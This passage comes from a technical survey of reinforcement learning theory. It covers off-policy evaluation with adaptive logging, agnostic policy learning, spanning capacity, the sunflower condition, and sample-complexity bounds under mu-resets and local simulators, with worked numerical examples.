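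The method also handles logs from a behaviour policy that was learning while it collected the data. The policy's propensities depend on earlier outcomes, so the observations are dependent, and the proof uses a martingale inequality for weighted averages. A learning algorithm typically stops trying actions that seem poor, which breaks the overlap assumption. The method allows the propensities of those actions to fall almost arbitrarily fast. If the propensities of the best policy's actions fall no faster than $t^{-q}$, for some $q$ between 0 and 1, the loss shrinks roughly as $T^{-(1-q)/2}$. At $q=0.5$, halving the loss takes 16 times as much data.

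The analysis relies on known propensities. Online platforms can log these, but hospital records usually lack them, and they are hardest to estimate for rare actions, which have the largest weights.

### Partial coverage with approximate values

Learning a model by keeping a separate count for every state-action pair is impractical when there are very many states. Planners then often choose a Q-function from a restricted class, and partial coverage becomes harder to handle. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) considers two standard assumptions about such a class. The first is that it contains the true optimal Q-function. The second, Bellman completeness, is that applying the Bellman operator to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class.

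The paper proves that these assumptions and partial coverage together do not guarantee learning from a reasonable number of samples. Estimating the optimal Q-function is therefore only part of the difficulty, so the paper splits the loss into an estimation error and a "decision complexity", which measures how hard it is to turn the available information into a good policy.

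## Large state spaces with a given policy class

Counting next states works only if the agent sees each state-action pair many times. An agent whose states are camera images or passages of text may never see the same state twice. Its designer can still give it a policy class, such as 1,000 candidate controllers. A union bound over these policies depends only on the logarithm of their number, which is about 6.9, but it requires data on which the agent can evaluate all of them. Collecting such data can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon.

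### Competing with the best policy in the class

In agnostic policy learning, the learner receives a policy class $\Pi$ and must return a policy $\hat\pi$ that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, satisfies

$$V(\hat\pi)\ge\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi)-\varepsilon.$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of an episode of $H$ steps from the start distribution, and the total reward lies between 0 and 1. The learner does not assume that $\Pi$ contains an optimal policy, so the guarantee limits the estimation error to $\varepsilon$ but does not limit the restriction loss, which depends on $\Pi$. Li's (2025) doctoral thesis on this problem, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, compares this approach with methods that assume a class of models or value functions containing the true one. Taking the best policy for each member of such a class always gives a policy class of at most the same size, but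 a policy class does not yield a class of models.

The simplest method is to run every policy separately and keep the one with the highest average reward. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, this takes

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

episodes per policy. For 1,000 policies, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 2,120 episodes each, or 2.12 million in total.

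The alternative is the random-action method of Kearns, Mansour and Ng, which reuses the same episodes for all policies and counts only those that match the policy's choices throughout. With $G_i$ as the total reward of episode $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{|A|^H}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb 1\{\pi\text{ matches episode }i\}\,G_i.$$

The estimator is unbiased, with a variance of at most $|A|^H$ per episode. With two actions and 20 steps, an episode matches a given policy with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. Bernstein's inequality and the union bound then give the same guarantee with about 9.0 billion episodes, of which about 8,600 match any given policy.

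Random actions need about 4,300 times as many episodes here as testing each policy separately, and they need fewer only for classes of more than about 4.3 million policies. The class size enters the episode count for random actions through its logarithm, so a trillion policies would require only three times as many episodes as 1,000. The factor $|A|^H$ arises because the same data must serve every policy, and it does not depend on the class.

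*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier theorem that for some policy classes every method needs on the order of $\min\{|A|^H,|\Pi|,|S||A|\}/\varepsilon^2$ samples, even with a generative model. For example, suppose 20 binary choices lead to about a million endpoints, each of 1,000 policies reaches a different one, and only one of those 1,000 endpoints gives a reward. Trying a policy shows only whether its own endpoint gives the reward, so a learner has to try about 500 policies on average, although $\ln|\Pi|$ is only 6.9.

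### Spanning capacity

Jia and colleagues introduced the spanning capacity $\mathfrak C(\Pi)$, which measures how many state-action pairs a policy class $\Pi$ can reach. In a deterministic environment, the class's reach at step $h$ is the number of state-action pairs that at least one of its policies reaches at that step. The spanning capacity is the largest such number over all steps and all deterministic environments with the given states, actions and horizon.

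Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and each policy takes action 1 in exactly one state and action 0 everywhere else. With two steps, a policy that starts with action 1 must take action 0 next, while one that starts with action 0 can take either action next. The class can therefore reach at most three state-action pairs at the second step. In general, each step adds at most one new branch, so the spanning capacity over $H$ steps is $H+1$. With 20 steps, the spanning capacity is 21 whether there are 50 states per step and 1,000 policies or a million states per step and 20 million policies.

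Another class of the same size can have a much larger spanning capacity. Suppose each of 1,000 policies has a different temperature threshold for running the machine slow. An environment can choose each temperature so that the next action halves the set of policies consistent with the actions so far. After ten steps, every policy has followed its own path, so the spanning capacity is 1,000. If the threshold can be any real number, the spanning capacity over 20 steps is $2^{20}$, even though the VC dimension of the class is 1. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) note in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that linear policies and many other useful classes also have exponentially large spanning capacity.

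For any class, the spanning capacity is at most $\min\{|A|^H,|\Pi|,|S||A|\}$, so it never exceeds the worst-case cost above.

### Matching bounds with a generative model

With a generative model, spanning capacity determines the cost of learning almost exactly. Jia and colleagues prove that every class can be learned with

$$O\left(\frac{H\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}\right)$$

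samples, and that every method needs at least

$$\Omega\left(\frac{\mathfrak C(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

in the worst environment.

The upper bound uses the trajectory trees of Kearns and colleagues, except that the learner samples a next state and reward only for state-action pairs that some policy in the class can reach in the current tree. Each finished tree is part of a deterministic environment, so it has at most $\mathfrak C(\Pi)$ pairs at each step and $H\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)$ in total. As in the original method, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over $\Pi$ give how many trees suffice.

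For the 1,000 policies with one exception each, the same guarantee as before requires 2,120 trees of at most 420 simulator calls each, about 890,000 in total. A single full tree would need 2.1 million calls, and running each policy separately would need 42 million. For the 1,000 thresholds, the general bound is 20,000 calls per tree, so sharing trees offers no comparable saving over running each policy separately.

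The proof of the lower bound takes the deterministic environment that attains the spanning capacity and gives one of its $\mathfrak C(\Pi)$ reachable pairs a slightly higher average reward than the others. Each sample gives information about only one pair, so finding the best policy is as hard as finding the best of $\mathfrak C(\Pi)$ slot machines, even if the transitions are known in advance.

The upper bound also holds if the learner can return only to states it has already seen, a form of access called a local simulator. The lower bound holds even if the learner can query any state.

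### Why bounded spanning capacity is not enough online

An online learner chooses a policy, runs it from the start distribution and observes the episode. It cannot reset to a state of its choice. If the start state and all transitions are deterministic, it can still return to any state by repeating the same actions, so the bounds for a generative model still apply. Random transitions can make learning much harder.

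Jia and colleagues prove this with a family of classes indexed by an integer $\ell$ between 2 and $H$. For large enough $H$, and for $\varepsilon$ below a constant times $1/H$ but not exponentially too small, with $\varepsilon^{-\ell}\le2^H$, there is a class of $O(\varepsilon^{-\ell})$ policies with spanning capacity $O(H^{4\ell+2})$. To reach a loss of order $\varepsilon$ with failure probability 1/8, any algorithm needs at least

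$$\Omega\left(\min\left\{\varepsilon^{-\ell},2^{H/3}\right\}\right)$$

episodes on average in some environment. With $\varepsilon=2^{-\sqrt H}$ and $\ell=\sqrt H$, the spanning capacity is at most $2^{O(\sqrt H\log H)}$, but learning takes $2^{\Omega(H)}$ episodes. No polynomial in the spanning capacity, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$ can cover all of these cases.

The hard environments consist of $2^{2H}$ combination locks, and every episode starts in a random one. In a small fraction of the locks, a particular sequence of actions raises the chance of a final reward from one half to three quarters. In the rest, actions do not affect the reward. The states are labelled so that a first visit does not reveal whether an action was correct. A learner could solve a lock by trying it repeatedly, but when $H = 20$ steps there are about 1.1 trillion locks, and it would typically take 1.3 million episodes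 before any lock repeats. With a generative model, the learner can query the same lock any number of times.

### The sunflower condition

For the class with one exception per policy, a small change to the random-action method solves the online problem. The learner picks one of 21 core policies instead of choosing every action at random. One core policy always takes action 0, and each of the others takes action 1 in every state at one step and action 0 at all other steps. An episode produced by any policy in the class contains action 1 at most once, so some core policy could also have produced it. The learner weights each matching episode by the inverse of the fraction of core policies that match it. No weight exceeds 21, compared with a million for fully random actions, and about 181,000 episodes are enough for all 1,000 policies.

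Jia and colleagues generalise this idea with the sunflower condition. A class is a $(K,D)$-sunflower if it has a core of at most $K$ policies and, for each policy $\pi$ in the class, a set $S_\pi$ of at most $D$ states. Any stretch of an episode that $\pi$ could produce must either match the actions of a core policy or pass through a state in $S_\pi$ after its first state.

For example, suppose each step has one junction, a state where a policy may take either action, and every policy takes action 0 in all other states. With 20 steps, the class contains $2^{20}$ policies. The same 21 policies can serve as the core, with the junctions as the special states. Every policy in the class matches the core between junctions, since it takes action 0 there.

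With both bounded spanning capacity and the sunflower condition, their algorithm POPLER learns any such class online from

$$\tilde O\left(\left(\frac1{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{HD^6\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^4}\right)K^2\ln\frac{|\Pi|}\delta\right)$$

episodes, where $\tilde O$ hides further logarithmic factors. Neither condition is enough alone. A class that can reach all $2^H$ endpoints of a binary tree has a core of one policy and $D=H$, but its spanning capacity makes learning exponentially expensive. Whether online learning always requires the sunflower condition is an open question.

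The exponents in this bound are large. In the junction example, where the spanning capacity is at most $2H$, the bound at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is smaller than the one for fully random actions only for 69 or more steps, ignoring constants and hidden logarithms.

### A small learned model for each policy

For each policy $\pi$, POPLER learns a Markov reward process (an MDP without choices) rather than a model of the whole environment. The states of this process are the start, the special states of $\pi$ and the end of the episode. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the probability that $\pi$, starting in $s$, reaches $s'$ without passing through another special state. The process also includes the average reward that $\pi$ collects along the way. If these probabilities and rewards are exact, the value of the process equals the value of $\pi$ in the full environment, however many states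 that environment has.

Suppose a policy has two special states, $u$ and $v$. It reaches $u$ first with probability 0.2 and $v$ first with probability 0.1, and it goes from $u$ to $v$ with probability 0.5. The probability of reaching $v$ is then $0.1+0.2\times0.5=0.2$. The algorithm uses such calculations to decide where it needs more data:

1. It collects episodes from the start with randomly chosen core policies.
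2. For every policy, it estimates the reward process from the shared data and calculates how likely the policy is to reach each of its special states.
3. If a special state without its own dataset has an estimated probability above $\varepsilon/(6D)$, the algorithm runs that policy to reach the state and continues from there with random core policies. The resulting dataset serves every policy that has this special state.
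4. When no such state remains, it calculates the value of every policy in its reward process and returns the best one.

Spanning capacity limits the number of datasets. The proof shows that, for each selected state, some policy in the class has a true probability of at least $\varepsilon/(12D)$ of reaching it. The highest probability of reaching each state under any policy in the class, summed over all states, is at most $H\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)$, so there are at most $12HD\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)/\varepsilon$ datasets. Ignoring the remaining special states changes a policy's value by at most $\varepsilon/4$.

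The proof takes a union bound over $\Pi$ in two places. One covers the estimated transition probabilities and rewards in all the reward processes. For a dataset of $m$ episodes that reached state $s$, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of at most

$$K\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4|\Pi|D(D+1)/\delta)}{m}}$$

for all policies with $s$ as a special state and all their next special states at once. The factor $K$ comes from the largest possible weight. A version of the simulation lemma then turns these errors into value errors, with a factor that depends on $D$ instead of the number of states in the environment.

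The other union bound covers the dataset sizes. The number of successful attempts to reach a special state is random, and too few would make the estimates unreliable. The algorithm selects states and policies based on earlier data, so the proof covers all possible state-policy pairs, of which there are at most $D|\Pi|$.

For infinite classes, Li's thesis gives generative-model bounds in which the Natarajan dimension, which for two actions is the VC dimension, replaces the logarithm of the class size. The bounds still depend on the spanning capacity. Jia and colleagues give an infinite class for which both the dimension and the spanning capacity are small. Each state is a real number, and each policy takes action 1 only in one unit interval at one step. No policy can take action 1 in two different intervals, so the class has VC dimension 1, and its spanning capacity is still $H+1$.

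### Restarting from a fixed distribution

Spanning capacity describes the worst environment, but a particular environment may be much easier, and coverability measures how hard it is. Coverability is the smallest number $C$ for which, at each step, some distribution over states gives every state at least $1/C$ of the probability that any policy in the class visits it. Its largest value over all environments is the spanning capacity, up to whether one counts states or state-action pairs. Jia and colleagues asked whether a learner with a generative model could learn from a number of samples that depends on the coverability of its actual environment.

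Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that it can't in general. For every $H$, they construct a class of $2^H$ policies and a family of environments with two actions, $2^{O(H)}$ states and coverability 2. Any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class within 1/8 of the best needs at least $2^{\Omega(H)}$ samples in some environment. At each step after the first, the useful states have $2^H$ possible appearances and the useless ones have $2^{2H}$, so a learner that queries states at random almost never finds a useful one. Although some distribution covers the useful states, the learner can't find it.

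The result holds even if the class satisfies a strong condition called policy completeness. For every policy in the class and every step, the class must also contain a policy that takes the best action in every state at that step, assuming the agent follows the original policy afterwards.

The natural remedy is $\mu$-resets, which let the learner begin an episode from the usual start or, at any step $h$, from a state drawn from a fixed distribution $\mu_h$. The concentrability of $\mu$ is the largest ratio, over all policies in $\Pi$, states and steps $h$, of the probability that the policy visits the state at step $h$ to the state's probability under $\mu_h$. If the concentrability is bounded and the class is policy-complete, Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP) succeeds. PSDP chooses the policy for the last step first and works backwards, restarting from $\mu_h$ at each step. The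 number of episodes it needs is polynomial in the concentrability, $|A|$, $H$, $1/\varepsilon$, $\ln|\Pi|$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$.

No method achieves this guarantee without policy completeness. For every horizon $H$, Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct a class of $2^H$ policies, a family of environments with two actions and $2^{O(H)}$ states, and a reset distribution with concentrability 6. Any deterministic algorithm that returns a policy from the class within 1/16 of the best needs at least $2^{\Omega(H)}$ episodes in some environment in the family, although $\ln|\Pi|$ grows only linearly in $H$ and is 13.9 when $H = 20$.

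The environment is again a combination lock, and the learner practically never sees the same state twice. Each policy in the class is a fixed sequence of actions. From the true start, the correct sequence always earns 1, the sequence that differs only in its last action earns 0, and every other sequence earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Restarts could help the learner find the correct sequence from the end backwards, but the reset distribution mixes three types of state that look alike:

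| Type of restart state | Probability | Average reward, correct remaining actions | Average reward, only the last action wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Distractor | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mixture | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Any other sequence ends in a bad state and also earns 1/2 on average. The learner therefore learns nothing from the rewards after a restart and has to guess the whole sequence from the start.

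The class here contains a policy that is optimal from the true start, but none that is optimal in every state, because good and distractor states require opposite last actions. The learner never reaches a distractor state from the true start, but these states make its restarts uninformative.

### When the class contains an optimal policy

This construction left open whether $\mu$-resets are enough if the class contains a policy that is optimal in every state, an assumption called realizability. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, answered the question with the help of the AI model GPT 5.6 Pro. The answer depends on how coverage is defined. All-policy concentrability uses the same ratio as before but considers every possible policy, including those outside the class. Pushforward concentrability is stronger still. It bounds

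$$\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\mu_{h+1}(s')}$$

for every state $s$ at step $h$, action $a$ and next state $s'$, whether or not any policy can reach $s$ from the start.

Bounded all-policy concentrability does not prevent exponential sample complexity for deterministic algorithms. For large enough $H$, there is a realizable class of $2^H$ policies, a family of environments with two actions and $2^{O(H)}$ states, and a known reset distribution with all-policy concentrability at most 4. On this family, any deterministic algorithm needs $2^{\Omega(H)}$ episodes to return, with constant probability, a policy from the class within 1/8 of the best.

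In this environment, only the first half of the actions matters from the true start. To prevent the learner from finding them backwards, the reset distribution for the first half includes "verifier" states, from which the second half matters too. A restart in the first half leads to one of four equally likely types of state, with these final rewards:

| Remaining actions | Good | Bad | Verifier | Neutral |
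|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in the first half | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Right in the first half, wrong in the second | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| All right | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the first two rows, the learner receives rewards of 0 and 1/2 equally often, so it can't determine whether its first-half actions were correct. Only a completely correct sequence changes what it observes. Restarts in the second half never lead to verifier states, so the learner can't find the second half of the sequence separately.

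Pushforward concentrability rules out this construction because it requires $\mu$ to cover verifier states in the second half as well. If it is at most $C$ and the class is realizable, Li's algorithm BlockPSDP returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best from

$$O\left(\frac{(|A|C)^{2\sqrt H}H^{3/2}}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{H|\Pi|}\delta\right)$$

episodes. It divides the horizon into $\sqrt H$ blocks of $\sqrt H$ steps and works backwards. For each block, it restarts at the beginning of the block, takes random actions until the end, and then follows the policy it has already chosen for later blocks. The random actions allow it to evaluate every policy in the class on the same episodes, at a cost of $|A|^{\sqrt H}$ instead of $|A|^H$.

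Let $e_k$ be the average loss when starting from $\mu$ at block $k$, and let $\eta$ be the estimation error within one block. The proof shows that

$$e_k\le\eta+C\,e_{k+1}.$$

The factor $C$ arises because the optimal policy may enter the next block with a different distribution over states than $\mu$. Bounding the effect of this difference by $C$ requires realizability. If the comparison policy is optimal everywhere, the learned policy can't do better in any state, so every difference in value is non-negative and changing the distribution multiplies the average by at most $C$. Otherwise, the average under $\mu$ could be small because gains in some states offset large losses in others.

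Suppose $H=100$, $|A|=2$ and $C=2$. Ignoring constants, $1/\varepsilon^2$ and logarithms, the sample sizes in the proof add up to about $2.7\times10^{11}$ episodes, compared with $1.3\times10^{30}$ when every action is random. With one-step blocks, as in PSDP, the error could double 99 times.

Under the same restrictions on the algorithm and its accuracy as in the other lower bound, no method can avoid exponential growth in $\sqrt H$. For large enough $H$, there is a realizable class of $2^{\sqrt H}$ policies and a family of environments with two actions and $2^{O(\sqrt H)}$ states for which learning takes at least $2^{\Omega(\sqrt H)}$ episodes, even with a known reset distribution whose pushforward concentrability is at most 8. The learner must either guess a sequence of $\sqrt H$ actions or detect a reward difference that shrinks by a factor of four with every block.

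| Policy class | Coverage by the reset distribution | Dependence on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-complete | Bounded for the class | Polynomial |
| Contains an optimal policy | Bounded for all policies | Exponential in $H$ |
| Contains an optimal policy | Bounded pushforward | Exponential in $\sqrt H$ |
| Agnostic | Bounded pushforward | Exponential in $H$ |

The last row follows from Krishnamurthy and colleagues' construction, whose reset distribution also has bounded pushforward concentrability.

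### Combining resets with returns to earlier states

The lock with distractor states is easy to solve if the learner can also return to states it has already seen. It can return to a state at the last step, try each action repeatedly, and tell from the rewards whether the state is good, bad or a distractor. It can then use these results to classify states one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

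Krishnamurthy and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for Block MDPs. In a Block MDP, a small number of hidden states produce possibly infinitely many observations, and each observation can come from only one hidden state. The learner doesn't know which observations come from the same hidden state. With both $\mu$-resets and a local simulator, the algorithm returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in any given class. The number of episodes is polynomial in the pushforward concentrability, the number of hidden states, $|A|$, $H$, $1/\varepsilon$, $\ln|\Pi|$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$. The class does not have to be policy-complete or contain an optimal policy.

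The algorithm builds a learned model called a policy emulator, a small MDP whose states are observations sampled from $\mu$. The emulator must give every policy in $\Pi$ a value within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, but its transition probabilities need not match those of the real environment. By the same argument as in step 1 of the basic proof, choosing the policy with the highest value in the emulator loses at most $2\varepsilon$. The learner needs both kinds of restart to build the emulator.
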